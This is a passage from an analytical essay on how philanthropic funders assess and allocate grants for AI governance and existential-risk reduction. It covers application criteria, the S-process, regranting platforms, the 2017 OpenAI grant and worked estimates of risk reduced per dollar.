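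The example assumes that the first dollars do the most good. That may not be true of a worldwide halt, because an agreement covering half the world's computing power could be worth much less than half as much as one covering all of it. If a campaign for a halt needs $60 million to have any effect, giving it $50 million is a waste. Grants can also work against each other, for example if one helps American companies stay ahead and another funds a campaign to make them stop. Convergence Analysis recommends steps that serve several strategies, but says that where none exist, it may be better to commit fully to one strategy or a few compatible ones.

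In 2026 a middle position gained support within the AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

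This plan is attractive because it slows development at the point where people are most likely to lose track of it, while everyone keeps the benefits of existing models. A company that went through six such generations and waited 75 days each time would take 450 days longer in total, which could be enough to find a serious fault in one of the models. A law would also free each company from the fear that its American rivals will use the delay to overtake it.

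Critics have two good objections. Companies in other countries might not wait, so a purely American rule would bring back the question Muehlhauser asked in 2020. The plan also comes from a company that is already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that the rules would serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check details such as who does the testing and whether small developers could afford it, but a rule can help both Anthropic and the public.

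Donors who disagree about all this can still fund some of the same work. In 2023 Muehlhauser thought it more important to be able to slow AI down later, during the most dangerous period, than to slow it down now. He therefore recommended ways of shutting down large clusters quickly, which Tallinn also wants and which would make a rule on pacing easier to enforce. But even these measures might not be beneficial overall. Muehlhauser noted that a cyberattack could disable remote shutdown mechanisms on chips, and whoever controlled the mechanisms would have a great deal of power over everyone else's AI.

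## How grantmakers assess an application

Several organisations may offer to pursue the same policy goal, and a grantmaker has to judge which could do it, often from a short document and a few conversations. Coefficient Giving published detailed instructions for applicants to its open call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026.

### One call from start to finish

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asked applicants to start with an expression of interest, a form that should take no more than an hour. Coefficient aimed to answer everyone within three weeks, usually without feedback. Applicants who passed spent another two to six hours writing a full proposal, and within three more weeks Coefficient told them whether it would begin its main investigation. In that investigation, a member of staff questioned the applicant and worked out a final budget with them.

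The call covered six subject areas:

- Technical AI governance, such as methods for testing models or protecting them from theft
- Government policy proposals, in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- Policies that leading AI companies could adopt or that governments could require of them
- International governance, including cooperation between rival states
- Law, including liability and antitrust
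- Strategic analysis and threat modelling, such as forecasts of how quickly AI will advance

Applicants could ask for money for research, training, general support or something else, such as a database of AI incidents. All of the work had to be relevant to catastrophic risk.

Coefficient gave six criteria for judging applications. The table applies them to an invented think tank that wants $400,000 a year for two years to design rules for auditing AI companies.

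| Criterion | What Coefficient wants to know | A possible worry about the think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Is there a plausible path from the work to a lower catastrophic risk? | No regulator has the power to order audits |
| Track record | Has the applicant managed similar projects, or shown promise? | The staff know privacy law but are new to AI |
| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant decide well under uncertainty and explain the reasoning openly? | The plan gives a minor rule as much time as the main one |
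| Project risks | Does the applicant know the main ways the project could fail or do harm? | Weak audits could give officials false confidence |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable, counting the time the project takes from other people? | It involves long interviews with 60 busy engineers |
| Scale | Is the grant a suitable size? | None, since the request is within the usual range |

The expression of interest mainly tested the first three. Coefficient set no weights or pass mark, and planned to fund every application above its general bar. The decision therefore depended heavily on who read the application, because two investigators could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to fund the think tank.

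The criterion on project risks covers sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a project would do more good than harm. Coefficient wanted applicants to pick out the risks that mattered rather than list everything that could go wrong. This is a reasonable test of judgment, although an applicant who wants the money has an obvious reason to leave out the worst risk.

For a first grant, Coefficient usually preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible renewal once there was more evidence. If ten new organisations each want $5 million, and a grantmaker can tell which three are good only after watching them for a year, funding all ten in full costs $50 million. Giving each of them $500,000 first, and then another $4.5 million to the best three, costs $18.5 million. But the three good organisations then spend a year smaller than they should be.

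Coefficient suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year try other funders first. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of the call, listed several such funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge and Longview. It also gave examples of work the grants could support, such as the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and the GovAI and Horizon fellowships. These examples help applicants, but they probably also encourage proposals that resemble existing work.

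Coefficient held general support to a higher standard than project grants, because it had to judge everything the organisation might do with the money. It looked for a strong record, sound finances and future plans close to what had already worked. An organisation that wanted to change direction was supposed to ask for a project grant instead. This protects the funder, but it favours organisations that plan little change when giving out unrestricted money. If Sandberg is right that unrestricted money let the Future of Humanity Institute pursue unfashionable ideas, the rule may make it harder for other organisations to do the same.

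Coefficient Giving also limits funding for indirect expenses such as administration. According to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, universities can add no more than 10% to a project's direct costs for these expenses, and other organisations usually no more than 15%.

Coefficient closed the call because it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. Other funders still run open calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The application form took under an hour, and the foundation promised a final decision within eight weeks. The call closed in October.

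### Hits-based giving

Coefficient's criteria don't require a project to be likely to succeed. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued for "hits-based giving", which he compared to venture capital. He thought a funder should accept that most of its grants will fail if a few could do enough good to make up for the rest, and he was willing to back work with a 90% chance of failure. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

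Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million. If each is sure to produce 2 units of benefit, the total is 20. If each instead has a 10% chance of producing 30 units and otherwise produces nothing, the expected total is 30. The second set is better on average but has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing completely. With 50 such grants, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A small funder whose grants all fail therefore can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgment, whereas a large funder can learn something from a long run of failures.

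*Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter that quotes an example from outside AI, the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams require 1,000 units of benefit, on their own scale, for each dollar. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient calculated that they would therefore pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. This implies that early repeal is worth 170 billion units, since 1% of that is 1.7 billion, or 1,000 per dollar. An AI law is much harder to value than cheaper shipping, which economists can at least try to estimate.

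In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger's example of a successful AI grant is one for training technical researchers. The first grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to a side project that students had started at Stanford. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and more than 80% of its alumni reportedly work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger admits that the most successful early grants often didn't look especially promising.

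The grant does seem excellent, but Berger chose it as an example after he knew how it had turned out. Judging the approach requires knowing how many similar grants Open Philanthropy made at the time and what became of them. A hit in governance is also harder to recognise than a training programme that grows twentyfold, because it is hard to assign credit for a law.

### Expanding organisations or founding them

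In the same letter, Berger contrasts two ways of running a grantmaker. Historically, Coefficient tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the next dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. If another dollar would do more good at a think tank than at a training programme, the funder should move money to the think tank until the difference disappears. This approach requires a standard that every grant has to meet, but not a grand strategy.

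Berger now wants his staff to pay more attention to creating new organisations. He says many of Coefficient's best grants far exceeded its standard, but only after someone had recruited a founder or helped set up the organisation. Coefficient would not have found those grants by comparing the applications it received.

The trade-off is largely about staff time. Suppose $1 million spent at the funder's usual standard does 1 unit of good, and a grantmaker has 100 hours to spare. She could use them to renew five grants of $1 million that each do 1.2 units, for a total gain of 1 unit over the usual standard. Or she could spend all 100 hours finding a founder for a new organisation. There is a 25% chance that it succeeds and can eventually use $20 million at 2 units per million, a gain of 20 units. Otherwise the first $1 million is wasted, and the funder loses the 1 unit which that money would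 have done elsewhere. The expected gain is

0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 1 = 4.25 units,

so founding looks much better, even if later grants to the new organisation take some more of her time. But if the decisions it was meant to influence come before it can grow beyond its first $1 million, success gains only 1 unit. The expected result is then a loss of half a unit, and the renewals are the better choice.

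Berger also warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The danger seems greatest when a funder dominates its field, as Coefficient does.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, predicts that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour, so an extra week of checks would delay nearly $700,000 of other grants. The post was meant to attract job applicants, but Coefficient has acted as if it believes the argument. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation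 to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety.

It makes sense for grantmakers to approve a plainly good grant quickly, since organisations need time to hire and money may be worth more if it arrives early. A policy grant that could do harm still deserves a critical review by a second person.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The governance call, by contrast, discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. Coefficient pays for successful referrals and uses scouts to look for founders.

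Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants start at $20 million and can exceed $200 million. Promising candidates submit a proposal and have a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient then aims to decide quickly. It automatically filters out ideas with no direct link to catastrophic risk and submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated.

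Tailwind covers part of AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. Someone who wanted to start an organization that audits AI companies would therefore fit well. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, describes the call as for technical AI safety "or the surrounding infrastructure". A think tank that drafts bills is a less obvious fit, although no rule excludes one. Coefficient has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

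Coefficient's staff were already looking for founders before Tailwind. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes how they identify a missing project and headhunt someone to run it. The projects they wanted included technology for verifying AI treaties, better incident reporting, and ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis. It is too early to say whether Tailwind will find good people for work like this.

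### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, relies on several evaluators who don't have to agree. Under its S-process, each evaluator states how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. These values normally fall as an applicant receives more, because an organisation funds its best plans first. An algorithm then allocates the money by taking the evaluators in turn and giving the next sum to the applicant where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.

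In an invented example, Alice and Ben each have $300,000 to allocate. The three applicants are an institute that designs audits, a fellowship and a project on treaties. The table shows how much Alice and Ben each value the first, second and third $100,000 that an applicant receives from either of them.

| | Audits | Fellowship | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10, 7, 4 | 6, 5, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
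| Ben | 8, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 5 |

Alice goes first and gives $100,000 to audits, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to treaties, which he values at 9. Alice then gives a second $100,000 to audits and Ben gives a second $100,000 to treaties, because these are now their best options, at 7 each. Alice values a third $100,000 for audits at only 4, so she gives $100,000 to the fellowship, which she values at 6. Ben finishes by giving a third $100,000 to treaties, which he values at 5. Audits end up with $200,000, the fellowship with $100,000 and treaties with $300,000.

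A committee that averaged the two sets of values and funded the highest averages would have given each applicant $200,000. The S-process gives more to treaties because Ben is enthusiastic, even though Alice thinks the project is nearly worthless. That suits hits-based giving, since an unusual idea needs only one strong supporter. It is riskier when Alice gives a project a low score because she thinks it could do harm, since her score doesn't stop Ben from funding it.

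Evaluators can also gain by being dishonest. Suppose Alice pretends to value the first two grants to audits at only 4 each. The algorithm now gives her first $200,000 to the fellowship, and Ben pays for the first $100,000 of audits himself. Alice then pays for the second, and Ben gives his last $100,000 to treaties. Each applicant gets $200,000. Alice's lie has moved $100,000 from treaties to the fellowship and, by her true values, improved the outcome from 26 to 31. But anyone who had heard her praise the audit institute would notice the low numbers. Zvi (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators can game the real process somewhat, but not without making it obvious.

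The algorithm can't improve the judgments that go into it. The blogger Zvi, who has been an evaluator for the fund several times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that even after working well beyond the required hours, he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. A value of 7 may therefore come from a careful reading of the budget or from a general impression of the founder, and the algorithm treats both the same way.

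The fund's 2026 round had six evaluators for its main track, including Shapira, and three for each of two smaller tracks, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). One smaller track was for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and protect freedom, and the other was for ways to use AI to help people with little power.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the S-process for many donors at once. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year can join, choose which evaluators to follow and bring in their own. Applicants answer four questions and can edit their answers after submitting them. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, which pays for careful work but also rewards evaluators for attracting donors. Zvi,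 who recommends the platform, was an evaluator in its first round. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the platform has decided that round's grants.

### Advisers, small funds and regrantors

Donors who don't want to compare applications themselves can leave that work to others. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies and recommends grants for wealthy donors, and runs its own funds. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to donate part of what they earn from their companies. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who each decide alone which grants to make.

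The table compares these methods with those of the larger grantmakers. Most of the figures come from Manifund's bulletin, and many of those are best guesses. The figures for average grants cover AI safety as a whole.

| | Typical size | Speed | Who checks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million on average in 2025 | From 12 days to months | An investigator and usually one colleague | Most grants, but not all |
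| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $390,000 on average in 2025 | About five months | Three or six evaluators | The recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet known | About two months | Evaluators whom the donors choose | A report on the first round |
| Donor advisers | Varies | Depends on the donor | The adviser's staff, then the donor | Some published evaluations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | Currently subject to delays | The fund's grantmakers | No recent report on its grants |
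| Manifund | $26,000 on average in 2025 | Days | One regrantor | Everything |

Manifund's method suits a researcher who needs $20,000 next week, since a month of checks could cost more than the grant, and one person's mistake does less damage on a small grant. It would be a poor way to decide on $20 million for a campaign to change the law. Governments use much more elaborate reviews. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds technical research. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after a review by outside experts and a moderation board.

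Advisers can do work that few donors would have time for, such as the interviews behind Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon. Founders Pledge published the results, so other donors could use them too. Longview's private advice can cover matters too sensitive for a public report, but outsiders have less chance to correct it.

Secrecy also creates extra work for applicants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking funding, describes applicants who answer the same questions on five slightly different forms. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. Two funders may each wait for the other to pay, or both may pay for the same thing. Manifund's public pages largely avoid this problem, though a regrantor may be less frank about an applicant's weaknesses when the applicant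 can read the comments.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and a Longview fund in 2023 and recommended both. It mainly examined how the grantmakers reasoned about their grants, because nobody could yet measure how much the grants had reduced catastrophic risk. This is a sensible way to catch careless grantmaking, but well-reasoned grants can still achieve nothing. The recommendation is also old, and Manifund describes the Long-Term Future Fund as being in a transitional period.

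### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then, in the words of The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "a little-known nonprofit research lab". Open Philanthropy gave the money as general support but expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research the grant would fund. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with another board member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

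Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI in its public account of the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could discount Open Philanthropy's judgment because of this disclosure, but the judgment was still not independent. Such ties are still common in the field. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the grantmaker's staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and argues that these ties also give staff useful knowledge.

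The reasoning behind the grant was partly right. Open Philanthropy saw early that OpenAI could become extremely important, and it had a board seat while the company set up a for-profit arm and took its first large investment from Microsoft. But it is hard to name a decision that Karnofsky changed by holding that seat. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several former colleagues founded Anthropic.

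Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, became a board member that same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't enforce its decision against opposition from the company's employees and investors. It isn't clear that the 2017 grant contributed to Toner's appointment, so her part in these events is weak evidence of what the grant achieved.

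The grant may also have done some harm by showing that a funder known for worrying about AI risk approved of OpenAI. The money probably mattered less than the approval, since other backers had already pledged $1 billion. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna, Moskovitz and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI, so they didn't profit from its later growth.

An investigator applying the criteria of the 2026 call could reasonably have praised the grant's ambition and still asked what Karnofsky would do if the other board members, the staff or a future investor disagreed with him. His single board seat gave him a vote and access to information, but he could not make the company follow his advice.

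## Estimating how much risk a dollar removes

A grantmaker can approve a think tank's application without estimating how much risk the grant will remove, but a donor needs at least a very rough estimate to compare the think tank with a technical laboratory or malaria nets. A few people have published their estimates.

### The formula

Governance research lowers risk by changing decisions. An estimate therefore starts with a list of the decisions that the work might affect, and multiplies three numbers for each:

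expected fall in risk = m₁c₁d₁ + m₂c₂d₂ + m₃c₃d₃ + …

Here m is the chance that the decision matters, which requires that somebody faces it and that the danger is real. The term c is the chance that the work changes the decision, counting only changes that would not have happened anyway, and d is the fall in risk if it does. The value of d is negative if the new decision is more dangerous. Dividing the total by the cost gives the risk removed per dollar.

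Suppose an institute spends $2 million working out how inspectors could check what a data centre is doing, and the research might affect two decisions.

| Decision | Chance it matters | Chance the work changes it | Fall in risk if it does | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national law on audits | 20% | 2% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.0004 points |
| A treaty on inspections | 5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point | 0.00025 points |

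The total is 0.00065 percentage points, or about one chance in 154,000. At that rate, cutting existential risk by 0.01 points would cost about $31 million.

All six inputs are guesses, and nobody could prove that 2% is a better guess than 6% or 0.7%. If every input is three times too high, the true price is 27 times higher, at about $830 million, and if every input is three times too low, it is about $1.1 million. A donor who would gladly pay the lower price might refuse to pay the higher one.

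### What $11.9 million would have to achieve

It is also possible to start from the price. Suppose a donor will pay $100 million to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, so to be worth the money it would have to cut the risk by

11.9 / 100 × 0.01 = 0.00119 points,

or about 1 in 84,000, for that year's work.

With 8 billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by 0.01 points prevents 800,000 expected deaths, so this donor would pay only $125 per life, compared with around $4,000 for malaria nets. Someone who cared only about people alive today and accepted the malaria-net price could pay $3.2 billion for the same reduction. At that price, GovAI would have to cut the risk by only 1 in 2.7 million. How much more a donor should pay for the sake of future people depends on how many there will be, which Thorstad's model puts in doubt.

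Nobody could tell from the final outcome whether GovAI had cut the risk by 1 in 84,000. If the risk started at 10%, it would now be 9.9988%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 10 billion copies of the world with GovAI and another 10 billion without it.

Judging a centre by the decisions it changes, instead of the catastrophes it prevents, is only a limited help. A risk reduction of 1 in 84,000 is equivalent to a 1.2% chance of changing a decision that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If all of GovAI's value came from rare successes of that size, it could justify its budget every year and still have an 89% chance of going ten years without one. A centre a tenth as effective would have a 99% chance, so ten years without a success would be very weak evidence of which kind of centre the donor had been funding. In practice, a centre probably also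 makes many smaller contributions, which are easier to find but hard to convert into an estimate of risk reduction.

### Published prices

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, interviewed Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, about the value of its "last dollar". If a funder takes its best opportunities first, the last dollar it gives away will do the least good. A dollar spent today can't be spent later, so the funder should pay for everything that would do more good than the last dollar and save the rest of its money.

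To set a floor for that value, Cotra looked for a project that could absorb billions of dollars, and chose technology for responding faster to new pathogens. If the money made the technology available in 2040 instead of 2041, it would remove part of one year's existential risk from pandemics. She estimated $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. She meant this to be conservative, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Later that month, in a question-and-answer session titled *AMA*, Cotra (2021) wrote that she was thinking about how much risk the last dollar would remove and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an answer, and Cotra left in 2025.

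In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much they would pay for a 0.01-point reduction in risk. Grilo (2022), in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*, quotes Zhang's own "very fragile" answer. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million if the estimate of the benefit was robust, and perhaps $300 million if the work was urgent. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the work but would have paid for research and early-stage projects. In September 2022 Zhang added that there were more reasons to raise these figures than to lower them, and worried about people basing large decisions on them. The median of the six answers Grilo collected from people or organisations is about $460 million.

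*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) suggests three prices. Sempere wrote the post for SoGive, a charity evaluator, a few years before publishing it in July 2026.

- An ambitious price of $5.4 million for 0.01 points. This is what funders would pay on average if they spent everything they had, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, and removed all existential risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. He thinks they should eagerly fund anything this cheap.
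- A benchmark of about $27 million, the median from a model of technical AI safety research. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in the field for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and had cut existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- A ceiling of about $3 billion. He imagined 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring a risk of 100% down to zero, and would reject anything that costs more per point than that.

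SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs to the benchmark. The ambitious price also depends on how much money funders have, so it would rise if the AI boom brought the surge of new philanthropy that Coefficient Giving expects.

Rethink Priorities built a more elaborate tool in 2023, its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. According to Sempere, under its default settings a project costing $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, with some chance of making things worse. If the 0.6% means percentage points, a reduction of 0.01 points costs $133 million to $333 million. Sempere's post gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which is about 80 times too low and looks like an arithmetic error. The settings illustrate how to compare hypothetical projects and are not a recommended price. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the research behind the model, warns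 that it is difficult to have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk.

The table shows what GovAI's 2025 spending would have to achieve at each price.

| Source of the price | Date | Price of 0.01 points | Cut in risk needed from $11.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, ambitious price | Published 2026 | $5.4 million | 1 in 4,500 |
| Sempere, technical research | Published 2026 | $27 million | 1 in 22,000 |
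| Zhang, robust estimate | 2021 | $100 million | 1 in 84,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, default settings | 2023 | $133 million to $333 million | 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 280,000 |
| Zhang, upper end | 2021 | $1 billion | 1 in 840,000 |
| Sempere, ceiling | Published 2026 | $3 billion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Cotra, floor for the last dollar | 2021 | $20 billion | 1 in 17 million |

The highest price is about 3,700 times the lowest, but this overstates the disagreement, because the prices don't all measure the same thing. Sempere uses headphones to illustrate the main confusion, which is between what something is worth and what it costs. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that, because he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, $20 billion for 0.01 points may be a good deal compared with global health work but a terrible one for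 a funder who can get the same reduction for $100 million.

Most of these prices are standards that a grant should meet, and none of them measures what a governance organisation has achieved. A donor would still have to estimate whether GovAI meets one.

### Attempts to evaluate organisations

Grilo tried to estimate how much risk a dollar removes when given to Founders Pledge's climate fund, rather than to its work on AI. He put the existential risk from climate change at 0.01%, between Toby Ord's guess of 0.1% and the researcher John Halstead's guess of 0.001%. He divided this by expected emissions up to 2100, then multiplied by the emissions that a dollar given to the fund would prevent. The head of Founders Pledge's climate team guessed that preventing a tonne of emissions cost between a hundredth of a cent and $10, a 100,000-fold range.

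On average, the fund removed 0.0064 points of risk per $1 billion, or 0.01 points for about $1.6 billion. In the median run of the simulation, it removed only about a hundredth as much, so almost all the estimated benefit came from the small chance that preventing emissions was extraordinarily cheap. Founders Pledge's staff agreed that climate work was not among the best ways to reduce existential risk, but said the fund partly serves members who want to give to climate causes anyway. A later commenter on the analysis used a climate risk ten times smaller, along with other rough inputs, and estimated a cost of $40 billion per 0.01 points.

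*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) covered around a dozen organisations to see whether numerical evaluations would be useful, but did not arrive at comparable figures. Sempere came closest with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The alliance's own model gave about 95% confidence that another dollar for its work would do more good than another dollar for AI safety. With Sempere's inputs, the figure fell to about 50%.

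He had more trouble evaluating CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He found its testimony to Congress thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had affected any policy, so he relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep funding CSET. This is a reasonable way for an outsider to guess at CSET's value, but it gives Open Philanthropy no independent check on its own judgement.

By Sempere's own count, his earlier review of 24 grants contained two significant mistakes, and another of his reviews contained significant errors in at least three of ten evaluations.

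### Averages and borrowed guesses

Even people who agree on every input can get different answers from the same model, depending on which average they use. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reports several for technical AI safety research. The median price of removing 0.01 points of risk is $27 million, but the mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and the price becomes enormous. Averaging the risk removed per dollar and then converting it into a price gives about $7.4 million. A donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation should use this last figure, since it comes from averaging the benefit itself. A donor who used the mean price instead would reject research that the model's results strongly support.

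The benchmark is also an average for the whole field, including its earliest and perhaps best work, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that money spent on existential risk now does 10 to 100 times less good than the first $1 billion did. If that is even roughly right, the average could make the next grant look far more cost-effective than it is.

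Errors in a long multiplication partly cancel if they are independent. If three inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of three, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about seven, not 27. The product of independent guesses is still always less certain, in proportional terms, than any one of them. Sempere suggests that multiplying many wide ranges often produces a narrower one, which is true in comparison with the range from multiplying all the extremes together.

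The guesses are probably not independent. Someone who is optimistic about governance is likely to think that governments will face the important decisions, that they will listen to researchers and that good policy will greatly reduce the risk. If that optimism makes all three guesses too high, the errors compound when the guesses are multiplied, instead of cancelling out.

Estimates by different people can share errors too. Thomas Kwa used Zhang's price to value many other things in effective altruism. William Kiely got his $100 million, one of Grilo's six answers, by working backwards from another person's guess about how grants from the Long-Term Future Fund compare with global health grants, and he warned that this was the wrong method. A donor who sees several similar figures may think several people have checked the answer independently, when they have partly relied on one another's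 estimates.

### When several organisations share a success

Suppose an audit rule becomes law only if a research centre drafts it, a fellow in a senator's office takes it up and a campaign group persuades a second party to support it. The rule cuts existential risk by 0.003 points, which is worth $30 million to a donor willing to pay $100 million for a cut of 0.01 points. The research, fellowship and campaign programmes cost $15 million each.

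If a rule requires three programmes, an evaluator can truthfully credit each one with the whole reduction in risk, because there would be no rule without it. Three donors who each evaluate one programme will then all see $30 million of benefit for $15 million and fund it. Together they will spend $45 million on a reduction worth $30 million.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by dividing the credit. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here the rule passes only when the last programme joins, and each programme is last in a third of the orders. Each therefore gets credit for 0.001 points, worth $10 million, and all three donors keep their money.

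But dividing the credit can also mislead. If the other two programmes already have their funding, the last donor can and should buy the whole $30 million benefit for $15 million. Donors go wrong when each assumes that the others are already committed. Nobody can calculate Shapley values properly, because nobody knows what would have happened with every combination of participants. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

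The opposite error occurs when two centres would each have produced the same draft without the other. A donor who assesses them separately would conclude that neither achieved anything, because the draft would still exist if either one were removed.

### When the benefit might be negative

Uncertainty about whether a project lowers or raises risk can make an estimate unstable even when the other inputs are good. In the data-centre example, if each changed decision has a 40% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the price rises from $31 million to $154 million. At 55%, the project would be expected to do more harm than good, and few people could confidently tell which figure is right.

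A later comment on Grilo's climate analysis shows how easily the sign of an estimate can change. It suggests that more global warming might be good overall, because it would make food shortages less severe after a nuclear war or another disaster that blocked sunlight. If so, one of the fund's benefits would become a harm, even though the original calculations would stay the same.

### What rough numbers are good for

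An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 can still help show where people disagree. Sempere could point to the inputs he rejected in the model behind the alliance's 95% figure. If the alliance's staff had only written that their work was highly cost-effective, he could have disagreed but would have found it harder to explain why.

Rough numbers are also better for ranking similar projects than for valuing any one of them. Suppose two institutes want the same audit law. One asks for $1 million and has a 4% chance of getting it passed, while the other asks for $3 million and has a 6% chance. If the law would reduce existential risk at all, the first offers twice as much expected risk reduction per dollar, whether the law would cut that risk by 1 percentage point or by 0.001. A donor choosing between the institutes therefore doesn't need to estimate the size of the cut, which is the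 most uncertain input. The donor does need that estimate to compare the law with a treaty or with technical research.

When a donor ranks projects by estimated value, the top one tends to be overestimated, because errors in its favour help put it there. If the donor compares ten equally good projects, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of seven, the top one will tend to look almost 20 times better than it is. One remedy is to adjust every surprising estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to adjust it further when the evidence is weak.

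A participant in the forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects* (2023) takes the sensible middle position that grantmakers should make quick estimates to clarify their own intuitions, but that publishing them as charity ratings may not help donors much because they are so uncertain. The participant doesn't consider that publishing estimates also lets outsiders find errors, such as the one in Sempere's conversion.

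### What grantmakers report using

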